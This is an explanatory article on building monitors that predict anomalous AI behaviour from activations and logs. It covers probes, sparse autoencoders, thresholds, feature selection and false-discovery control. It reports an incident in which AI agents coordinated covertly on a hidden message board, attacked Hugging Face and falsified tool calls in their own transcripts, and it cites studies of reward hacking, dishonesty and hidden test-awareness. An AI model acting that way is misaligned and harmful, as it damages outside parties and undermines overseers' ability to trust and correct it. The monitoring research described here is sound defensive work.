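# Predicting anomalous AI behaviour from internal signals: selection, stability and causation

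## What is measured inside an AI system, and what counts as anomalous

Researchers who work on AI monitoring try to predict, from measurements taken inside an AI system, when it will act in ways its developers did not intend. They borrow from interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, and from the older practice of watching computer networks for faults and intrusions. Such unintended behaviour occurred in July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 AI agents (language models that act through software tools over long runs) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning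 and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI with the records.

Anomalous behaviour is behaviour outside what a system's developers meant it to do, or outside what they had previously observed it doing. The term includes deception, reward hacking (earning a good score by exploiting the way a task is graded) and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour). Behaviour can meet one part of the definition without meeting the other, as it did in the July case. Nobody at OpenAI intended the message board, but it was not new. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the first such notes between agents to May, so a monitor trained on records from May and June to recognise normal behaviour might well have classed the July messages as normal. Misuse was also common in the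 software cache that held the board. METR's impression was that, leaving aside the messages themselves, fewer than 5% of the cache's entries looked like legitimate use. It is also common for behaviour to be new but consistent with what the developers intended, as when a user writes in a language they never tested and the model answers well. The frequency of a behaviour therefore doesn't determine whether it is anomalous, and someone has to state what the system is for.

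### Activations

Telemetry is the data operators record from inside a system while it runs. For an AI system, it consists of activations, which are numbers the model computes, and logs, which record what the system did. A signal is any single quantity from either source that might predict behaviour.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 coordinates, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). The model has 26 layers, so reading each layer at a single point gives about 60,000 numbers per token, or about 61 million for a text of 1,024 tokens.

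That point is usually the residual stream, the running sum that a model passes from layer to layer. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes an update and adds it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, with any one layer contributing only a small fraction of the total. A measurement there captures whatever the earlier layers have passed on. The same group calculated that activations for 8 billion tokens, from three places in every layer of two small models, fill about 17 pebibytes of disk, or some 19 million gigabytes. An operator with live traffic can hardly store data at that rate, and has to reduce each vector to a few numbers as the model produces it.

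The simplest way to reduce an activation to one number is to project it onto a direction, a vector of length one in the space of activations. Projecting means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. In a toy model with three coordinates per token, projecting the activation (3, 4, 0) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The activation (4, −3, 7) is a longer vector, but it projects to 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Much of the field relies on the hypothesis that some directions correspond to properties a person could name. If so, the projection measures how strongly the property is present. Lieberum and colleagues cite several lines of evidence for this hypothesis.

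A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict labels from activations. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the weights in the toy model are twice the direction above and the constant is −6, the activation (3, 4, 0) scores σ(2 × 5 − 6) = σ(4), about 0.98, and the activation (4, −3, 7) scores σ(2 × 0 − 6) = σ(−6), about 0.002.

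A request contains many tokens, so the designer of a probe must decide how to combine their projections. If one token in a hundred projects to 5 and the others to 0, the average is 0.05 and the maximum is 5. A probe that averages will therefore barely register one alarming sentence in a long document, while one that takes the maximum will react to any stray token. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared several such rules for detecting conversations that might lead to significant harm. They used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and the rules that took every token into account did best. Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model computes the activations anyway, and the researchers estimate that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation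 of a second language model that reads the conversation.

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them: it is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Lieberum and colleagues give the two steps as

f(x) = g(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec,

where x is the activation, f(x) lists a strength for every entry in the dictionary, g sets small strengths to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a fixed penalty for every strength that is not zero. Suppose the toy dictionary contains (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). It can rebuild (3, 4, 0) exactly as three times the first entry plus four times the second, or as five times the last. The latter incurs one penalty where the former incurs two, so training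 favours it.

An entry, together with its strength on a given input, is a feature. Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latent" and keep "feature" for the concept that an entry may or may not capture. This distinction is a useful caution even for those who don't adopt their terms. People or other models assign meanings to the entries only after training, and they can be wrong.

Dictionaries contain far more features than there are coordinates in the activations they rewrite. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 coordinates, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 131,000 features for them. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines dictionaries of up to 262,000 features for the newer Gemma 3 models. Labelled examples of misbehaviour are far scarcer than features. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026)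 used 44 prompts to search dictionaries that each held more than 60,000 features, looking for those behind a kind of misbehaviour that spreads after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task).

### Logs

METR's investigators worked only from logs. One main source was 1.2 million entries from the message board, which made up about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. There were far more entries than messages and files because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments. The other main source was about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long.

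The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, in part because resets of its working environment wiped recent history. About 7% contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so that the transcript showed one command where another had run. All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The system under observation may therefore be able to edit its own log, and any signal drawn from that log is open to the same tampering. Activations might have provided a second source of evidence, since anyone who has a model's weights and the text it processed can regenerate them by running the model again. But OpenAI had locked away the model responsible for most of the activity, and METR could not query it.

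The logs of the surrounding network are further out still and contain nothing about the model itself, but they raised the alarms in this case. According to OpenAI, a security tool reported a sweep of network ports on 27 June, a second alert followed on 5 July after the agents' traffic had knocked out an internal service, and a third on 19 July concerned unusual requests tied to identity and access. The June alert was correct. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Even when an alarm is correct, someone has to understand what it is about, and finding the decisive step in logs of this size is a separate research problem.

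### Scores, thresholds and rare events

For any signal, an operator has to decide which values warrant an alarm. Suppose a probe gives two anomalous cases the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three normal cases the scores 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The operator flags every case that scores at or above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches one of the two anomalies (50% recall) and flags one of the three normal cases (a 33% false-positive rate). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches both anomalies without adding a false alarm. Raising it to 0.8 removes the false alarm but still misses one anomaly.

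AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores above a randomly chosen normal one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has six pairs of one anomalous and one normal case, and the anomalous case scores higher in five of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly when few false positives are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The best language-model monitor they compared it with caught 55%. AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, while an operator who can tolerate few false alarms cares only about the very top.

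Operators of large systems are in that position because anomalies are rare. Take a million requests, of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 anomalies. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal requests, which is 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,089 alarms in all, 90 are right, or 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of anomalies, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

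pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

On a test set in which half the cases are anomalous, the same detector would be right in 99% of its alarms. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their evaluation data this way, as is common, so precision figures from benchmarks deserve some suspicion. Better recall hardly improves precision when anomalies are rare, because a detector that caught all 100 anomalies would still be right in only 1% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

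A false-alarm rate of 1% is not a pessimistic assumption either. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set the threshold, and their selected probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts. Their findings informed probes now in use at Google.

Such a detector is still useful, because it cuts the number of requests to examine from a million to about ten thousand and raises the concentration of anomalies from one in 10,000 to one in 112. If a slower and more expensive monitor with the same error rates then examines only the flagged requests, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so nearly half the alarms are correct. This calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently. If both tended to flag the same odd but harmless requests,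 more false alarms would remain.

### Prediction, stability and causation

Error rates describe how well a signal predicts behaviour on the data at hand. They do not show whether the signal will still predict behaviour when the inputs or the model change, or whether changing the signal would change the behaviour. For example, a barometer's falling needle predicts storms year after year at a fixed weather station. If someone carries the barometer up a mountain, the needle falls even under a clear sky because air pressure drops with height, and the prediction fails until someone recalibrates the instrument. Pushing the needle down by hand does not cause rain. The barometer is still useful for warnings, which require only a prediction that holds where the forecaster uses it, but preventing a storm would require acting on a cause.

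The same distinctions apply to the July incident. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore a strong predictor of trouble. It was plausibly also a cause, since an agent with an impossible task has reason to look for ways around it. Repairing the tasks and running the agents again would test this directly. The length of an agent's reasoning is harder to interpret. Agents that reasoned for longer participated in the board more, which could mean that long reasoning makes agents more likely to misbehave, that hard tasks produce both, or that a longer run gives an agent more time to find the board. Separating these explanations would require varying the reasoning budget while holding the task and the model fixed.

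As for stability, OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company had already studied the incident in detail, so the claim is little evidence of how well the monitor would work on a different model or a form of misbehaviour nobody has yet described.

Researchers can test whether an internal signal causes a behaviour by changing the signal and observing what the model does. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared a model with a copy that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. For each feature, they subtracted its average strength in the original from its average strength in the misaligned copy, and kept the features with the largest shifts as candidates. They write that such shifts are "only correlational", so they then intervened on each candidate. While the model ran,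 they replaced its activations h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the size and sign of the change. A feature passed the test if changing it in one direction made the original model misbehave and changing it in the opposite direction made the misaligned copy behave better.

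## Choosing a few predictive signals from labelled examples

Ustaomeroglu and Qu had to cut more than 60,000 features down to a short list of candidates before they could intervene on any of them. Anyone who builds a monitor faces the same task. Researchers with labelled examples usually collect normal and anomalous runs, record activations at some layer, and combine them across tokens so that each run has one value per signal. They then rank the signals, keep the best k, fit a classifier to them, and test it on held-out runs that were not used for ranking, selection or fitting.

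### Collecting runs and reading activations

A classifier learns whatever separates the two sets of runs, which may not be the behaviour the researchers want to detect. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of searching for signals that detect politicians' names. If the negative examples are random words, a signal for any person's name will separate the two sets. If they are all names of other people, a signal for politics in general will also separate them. The normal runs therefore need to include near misses. For a deception monitor, these would be honest conversations about the same subjects as the deceptive ones and of similar length.

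A feature can predict labels well because it tracks the length of the texts rather than their content. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a single SAE feature that had an AUROC of about 0.99 on three news-classification tasks, and they attributed this to text length.

Nobody knows the best layer in advance, so researchers usually try several. For ordinary probes, Kantamneni and colleagues got the best results about halfway through each model, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and, by a slim margin, layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

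The best way to combine values across tokens depends on the kind of signal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trained classifiers on 20 SAE features for four text-classification tasks. With Gemma-2-9B, averaging each feature over the text gave a mean accuracy of 79.8%, compared with 69.1% for the final token alone. Pooling is less reliable for raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues took the maximum of each coordinate over all tokens, the probes did poorly, probably because a single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning.

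Some signals can be read only at certain token positions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes probes meant to detect whether a model has recognised a test without saying so. The best of ten probes reached a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks just before the model starts its reasoning, and 0.609 at the start of the reasoning. Deeper into the reasoning, scores on two of the benchmarks fell to near chance, although on another benchmark a different probe reached 0.86 at a later position. An operator who always read the last token, or always averaged across tokens, could miss such a signal.

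### Ranking signals one at a time

There are about 10^54 ways to pick 16 features from a dictionary of 16,000, so nobody can try them all. The common shortcut is to score each signal separately and keep the k with the highest scores. The simplest score is the absolute difference between the class means,

s_j = | (1/n₁) Σ x_ij over anomalous runs − (1/n₀) Σ x_ij over normal runs |,

where x_ij is the value of signal j in run i, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of anomalous and normal runs.

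This score depends on the scale of the signal. Suppose feature A averages 12 on anomalous runs and 10 on normal ones, with a standard deviation of 8 within each class, while feature B averages 0.9 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Feature A ranks higher because its means differ by 2, while B's differ by 0.8. But if both features are normally distributed within each class, A has an AUROC of only about 0.57 and B one of about 0.97. Dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation correctly ranks B first. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) note this weakness in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, but use the unscaled ranking because they keep 1,024 features. They cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that scaling helps mainly when fewer than 32 features are kept.

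Scoring signals separately has two other drawbacks. The top k may include several near-copies of one signal, which together predict little better than one of them alone. The ranking can also miss a signal that is useful only in combination with others. For example, if one feature responds to both deception and text length, and a second responds only to length, the second may have the same mean in both classes and so rank last. Subtracting it from the first would still improve the prediction.

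Gurnee and colleagues define a sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. They used sparse probes to look for more than 100 properties of text in seven models. The probes read neurons, the individual units inside a layer, rather than SAE features. They recommend choosing signals by difference of means when speed matters most. For a sweep over many values of k, they prefer to train a probe, drop the signals with the smallest weights and retrain, repeating until k signals remain. For small k, an exact search can prove that no other set of k signals fits better, but it takes much more computation.

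*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compares exhaustive search with the shortcut of ranking features by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R. On small synthetic problems, the ranking came close to the best F1 that exhaustive search could find but needed more features, possibly because some of them were redundant.

Keeping only a few signals also lowers accuracy. In Delisle and Tan's experiments with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy over the four tasks was 59.2% with one feature, 80.5% with 20 and 83.9% with 100, while a probe on the full activation reached 86.0%. Twenty features picked at random gave 48.3%. Some properties, possibly including dishonesty, are hard to detect with only a few neurons. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to false statements, small sets did badly, and performance kept improving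 until about 1,024 neurons, where accuracy reached 90% at the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected something like the model's surprise at an unexpected completion.

### L1-penalised regression

An alternative is to fit all the signals at once, with a penalty that removes most of them. L1-penalised logistic regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·x_i + b))) + λ Σ_j |w_j|,

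where y_i is +1 for an anomalous run and −1 for a normal one. The left-hand term is the prediction loss, which is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. The right-hand term is the penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer signals.

To see why many weights end up at exactly zero, take a signal whose weight is zero and raise the weight by a small amount ε. The loss falls by about gε, where g measures how well the signal matches the errors that the other signals leave. The penalty rises by λε. If g = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss falls by 0.003 and the penalty rises by 0.005, so the total gets worse. Halving ε halves both numbers and changes nothing. More formally, a weight stays at zero whenever

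| (1/n) Σ_i (t_i − p_i) x_ij | ≤ λ,

where t_i is 1 for an anomalous run and 0 for a normal one, and p_i is the probability that the classifier assigns to an anomaly. Under the more common L2 penalty, λ Σ_j w_j², the same step would add only 0.5 × 0.01² = 0.00005. Almost any signal with some relation to the errors therefore keeps a small weight, and the fit selects nothing.

The L1 penalty doesn't determine how to divide weight between duplicate features, which makes the result harder to interpret. When two features have identical values in every run, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 2, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same loss and the same L1 penalty of 2λ. The L2 penalties would be 4λ, 2λ and 4λ, so an L2 penalty would split the weight evenly.

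Real features are rarely identical, but many are strongly correlated. When two are, the one that fits the sample slightly better tends to get most or all of the weight, and a fresh sample of runs could reverse the choice. A feature's scale also affects selection, because a feature with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so it incurs a tenth of the penalty. Researchers therefore usually standardise features before applying the penalty.

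The arbitrary choice does little harm in a monitor as long as the correlation persists, because either feature gives much the same warning. But it can mislead someone who reads the list of selected features as an explanation, since a feature may have a weight of zero only because the regression selected a closely correlated one instead. Ranking by difference of means would have kept both. Researchers often combine the two methods. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues rank SAE features by difference of means and then fit an L1-penalised regression to the top k.

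### Selecting signals before splitting the data

Using the test runs to select signals can inflate the test accuracy. Suppose a researcher has 20 runs, half of them anomalous, and 60,000 signals that switch on or off at random and have nothing to do with the behaviour. The chance that a given signal agrees with the labels on at least 18 of the 20 runs is 211 in 1,048,576, so about 12 signals will do so by luck. The researcher picks those 12, then splits the runs at random into ten for training and ten for testing. Each signal is wrong on at most two of the 20 runs, so its accuracy on the test half will average at least 90%, even though it would average only 50% on new runs.

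Suppose the researcher first splits the runs into ten for training and ten for testing, before choosing any signals. About 59 signals will agree with all ten training labels, which looks even better. But they will be right only about half the time on the test runs, which will show the researcher that they are worthless.

The remedy is to set the test runs aside before looking at any labels, and to treat selection, standardisation and the choice of layer, token position and k as part of training. Cross-validation rotates the held-out portion through the training data, so researchers who use it have to repeat the selection in every rotation. Delisle and Tan select and standardise features afresh on each training fold, and they remove test texts that also appear in the training set. For agents with long transcripts, the split should be by run or by task, because neighbouring tokens from one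 run are so similar that putting some in both the training and test sets would also leak information.

Choosing between methods can also leak information from the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that if they had built probes from many SAEs and reported whichever scored best on the test data, they could have convinced themselves that SAEs were superior. They instead used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they pick the method with the best AUROC on validation data (a further portion held out from training) and report only that method's test score. They then compare the results with and without SAE probes among the candidates to measure what the SAEs add. They concede a slight leak, because they used test scores to choose k and the default SAEs. But they based those choices on trends across many datasets, and any bias would have favoured the SAE probes, which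 still performed worse.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected classifiers to need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels when trained on SAE features, if those features isolate the concepts a model uses. They assembled 113 binary classification tasks, such as recognising spam and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the final token of each text. They compared SAE probes using 16 or 128 features with five methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

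With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any size. However, validation data was of little use at the smallest sizes, because most methods scored perfectly on it and a tie-breaking rule favoured the SAE probes. Varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% did not help the SAE probes either.

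To test the effect of noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels. Corrupted validation labels are unreliable for choosing the best method, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. However, in a set of grammar judgments, about 25% of the labels were wrong according to the majority vote of three language models. On those mislabelled sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than logistic regression did, possibly because a one-feature classifier has little room to learn the mistakes.

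Earlier work that pooled features over all tokens had reported a small advantage for SAE probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues tried pooling on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes then beat the last-token baseline in 19.6% of cases, up from 2.2%. When the baseline also pooled tokens, with learned weights for each position, the figure fell to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing probes that used every token with a baseline that used only the last one.

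They conclude that SAE probes offer no consistent advantage over standard methods, but describe their study as one data point rather than a verdict on SAEs. They also note that even a perfect dictionary might help only a little with this kind of task. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) addresses the possible objection that errors in real datasets hide the benefit of SAEs. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88 on synthetic activations with known true features, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes. Those probes were trained on about 1.6 million activations, so the result doesn't show which method works better when data is scarce.

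Researchers still use this procedure to evaluate new dictionaries. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), for instance, averages features over tokens, ranks them by difference of means and fits a logistic regression, and also reports results on the 113 tasks. For an operator who only wants a detector, the evidence favours ordinary logistic regression on the activations as the default. SAE features still offer a list that a person can inspect, which is how Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that human and AI text in one of their datasets could be told apart largely by the final punctuation mark. They also found this flaw using ordinary logistic regression, by checking which tokens it responded to.

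### Learning from a handful of anomalies

In the experiments above, two training examples meant one of each class. Someone monitoring a deployed model is more likely to have a few confirmed anomalies and thousands of normal runs. Tyagi and Heimersheim studied this situation with 1 to 10 positive examples. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 normal emails. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B under pressure from the user, with 340 honest answers. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that a false answer under pressure was dishonest rather than mistaken.

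Using all the negatives worked better than discarding most of them to balance the classes. For the five best probes, AUROC rose by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 0.093 and 0.034 respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains in AUROC almost disappeared.

Sampling error explains part of this. If a signal has standard deviation σ in each class, the standard error of its difference of means is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of anomalous and normal runs. This is 0.63σ with five runs of each kind, and 0.45σ with five anomalous and 1,750 normal runs. More normal runs would barely reduce it further, because the five anomalous runs now account for nearly all the error. Across tens of thousands of signals, an error this large still produces many false discoveries in the top k.

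Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam from the few real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples this way worked best, adding 0.026 to AUROC and 0.104 to recall, about as much as doubling the number of real examples would have. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling was best. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance tended to fall, apparently because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. As they acknowledge, the method is harder to trust for real misalignment, because it would be hard to check whether the synthetic examples resembled the real behaviour.

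The title of their paper claims more than its results support. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and the benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over to text-message spam, where recall fell by 0.031. The researchers also picked the five best probes by AUROC and, to save scarce positives, kept no validation set for their main results. An operator who had to choose one probe beforehand might do worse. Still, the practical advice to keep the normal runs and weight the classes in the loss is easy to follow.

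### A complete pipeline for reward hacking

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) applied these steps to misbehaviour induced by fine-tuning. They trained six adapters for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and the hack adapter on examples of reward hacking, such as stuffing an answer with the keywords a grader looks for. They trained the other four on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples.

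The monitor uses activations from the last four layers of the model. At each layer, an SAE with 8,000 features encodes the activation of every token. The pipeline standardises the features and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces them with fewer weighted combinations that capture most of their variation. A logistic regression turns these combinations into a probability of hacking for that token and layer. The monitor averages the probabilities over tokens and then over layers, and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. PCA reduces the number of inputs without selecting any features. Each combination can draw on all 8,000, so the method doesn't produce a short list of signals to inspect.

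Wilhelm and colleagues trained the SAEs, PCA and classifiers on separate portions of the data, using only activations from the control and hack adapters, so the four mixed adapters were new to the monitor. They used GPT-4o's judgment of whether each answer gamed its evaluation as the ground truth for the test. The F1 scores for direct answers, without written reasoning, were as follows.

| Hacking examples in adapter's training data | Falcon3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
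|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor clearly detects something that increases with exposure to hacking data. Its average probability rose almost steadily with the share of hacking examples for Falcon and Llama, and levelled off for Qwen. When the models reasoned in writing, the signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that read one fixed position would not have suited both.

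The F1 scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how many of an adapter's answers are hacks. If that share is p, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.89 when p is 0.8. A high score on a heavily contaminated adapter therefore proves little unless p is known. The scores also don't give the false-positive rate, which an operator would need. The lowest score for Qwen is on the fully hacking adapter, one of the two that the monitor was trained on. The monitor would get the same score by flagging every answer if GPT-4o judged about 64% of them to be hacks.

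This is a plausible failure, because the training labels recorded which adapter was running, not what it did. An honest answer from the hack adapter counted as hacking, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the adapter. Labelling each training answer by its content would separate the behaviour from the adapter, because the classifier could then compare honest and dishonest answers from the same adapter. Given what Kantamneni and colleagues found, it would also be worth running a plain logistic regression on the raw activations to see whether the SAEs contribute anything.

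## Keeping chance findings out, and checking that the same features reappear

A held-out test set exposes worthless signals but doesn't stop them from being selected. For example, a researcher might have a dictionary of 65,536 SAE features, of which 50 really differ between anomalous and normal runs. The researcher tests each feature separately and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability that a feature unrelated to the behaviour would show a difference at least as large as the one observed, so about 5% of the 65,486 unrelated features, or 3,274, pass. If the test has 80% power (it detects a real difference four times out of five), 40 of the 50 relevant features also pass. Nearly 99% of the selected features are therefore chance findings.

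The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. This cuts the expected number of false selections to 0.05, but a feature needs a p-value below 0.0000008 to pass. If the test statistic follows a normal distribution, a test with 80% power at the 5% level has less than 2% power at the corrected level, so the researcher would find, on average, fewer than one of the 50 relevant features.

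A researcher who can tolerate a few false selections may prefer to limit their share of the list. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, define the false discovery rate as

FDR = E[V / R],

where R is the number of selected features, V is the number of those that are irrelevant, and the ratio counts as zero if the list is empty. The E stands for an average over many repetitions of the whole study. With a rate of 10%, any single list may still contain a larger share of irrelevant features.

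### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method for controlling this rate in 1995. The researcher sorts the p-values of all m features from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq / m,

where q is the target rate, and selects the k features with the smallest p-values. The reasoning is that about mt unrelated features will have a p-value below any cutoff t. If k features pass in all, the estimated share of false ones is mt/k, and this stays below q as long as t is at most kq/m.

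Suppose there are ten features, the target is 10%, and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.042 and 0.045. The limits for the first five places are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value exceeds its limit, but the fifth is within its limit, so all five features pass. The other five features fail if their p-values are all above their limits. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would keep only the first two features.

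The procedure can miss most weak signals. In the example with 65,536 features, it would find only one or two of the 50. With three times as many runs of each kind, however, it would again find about 40 of them, along with about four false ones instead of 3,274. The additional runs would have to include anomalous ones, which are usually scarce.

This guarantee requires valid p-values, and they won't be valid if the researcher treats tokens from the same run as independent observations. As Candès and colleagues note, the guarantee also covers only independent p-values and certain forms of dependence. SAE features can violate this condition because they often fire together in response to related concepts, and because some SAEs allow only a fixed number to be active at once, so one feature can displace another. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence, but it divides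 q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 11.7 for 65,536 features.

Nor can any correction for multiple testing remove a bias in the data, such as a difference in length between anomalous and normal runs.

### Model-X knockoffs

Testing features one at a time can also select a feature that predicts the label only through information it shares with another. Suppose one feature responds to deception, and a second responds to a formal tone that often accompanies deception. Both can pass the test because both differ between the classes. Candès and colleagues define relevance more strictly. They look for the smallest set of features such that, once these are known, the others give no further information about the label. In this example, the set contains only the first feature if tone adds no information once deception is known.

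The model-X knockoffs method compares each feature with a synthetic copy. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. The copies must also contain no information about the labels beyond what the original features contain, which is guaranteed if the researcher generates them without using the labels.

The researcher then fits a classifier to the originals and copies together, for example with the L1-penalised regression described earlier, and computes

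W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the weight of feature j and β̃_j is the weight of its copy. A relevant feature should beat its copy and have a large positive W. An irrelevant feature has no advantage, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The version called knockoff+ uses the smallest cutoff t for which

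(1 + number of features with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of features with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects every feature with W_j ≥ t. If 30 features have a W of at least 0.2 and two have a W of −0.2 or less, the estimate is (1 + 2)/30, which just meets a target of 10%. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method can never select fewer than ten features at this target. Someone who wants three signals for a monitor would have to set q to at least one third.

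The guarantee holds for any relationship between features and labels and for any number of features, but the runs must be independent and the researcher must know the joint distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues explain that the method requires knowledge about the features instead of the labels, and recommend it where unlabelled data is plentiful. AI operators have such data because they can record unlabelled activations from ordinary traffic. Candès and colleagues also give preliminary evidence that the method still works when the distribution is estimated from data.

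The usual way to make knockoff copies treats the features as jointly normal. The copies must have the same covariance matrix Σ as the originals, and the covariance between originals and copies must be Σ − diag(s). For features with variance 1, a common choice sets every entry of s to the smaller of 1 and twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) state these covariance requirements in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, where they use knockoffs to select a network's inputs rather than its internal features.

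This construction is weak when features are near-duplicates. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, Σ has eigenvalues 1.95 and 0.05, so s is 0.1 and each copy has a correlation of 0.9 with its original. Even a relevant feature can then hardly score higher than its copy. The method still controls the false discovery rate, but it misses more real signals.

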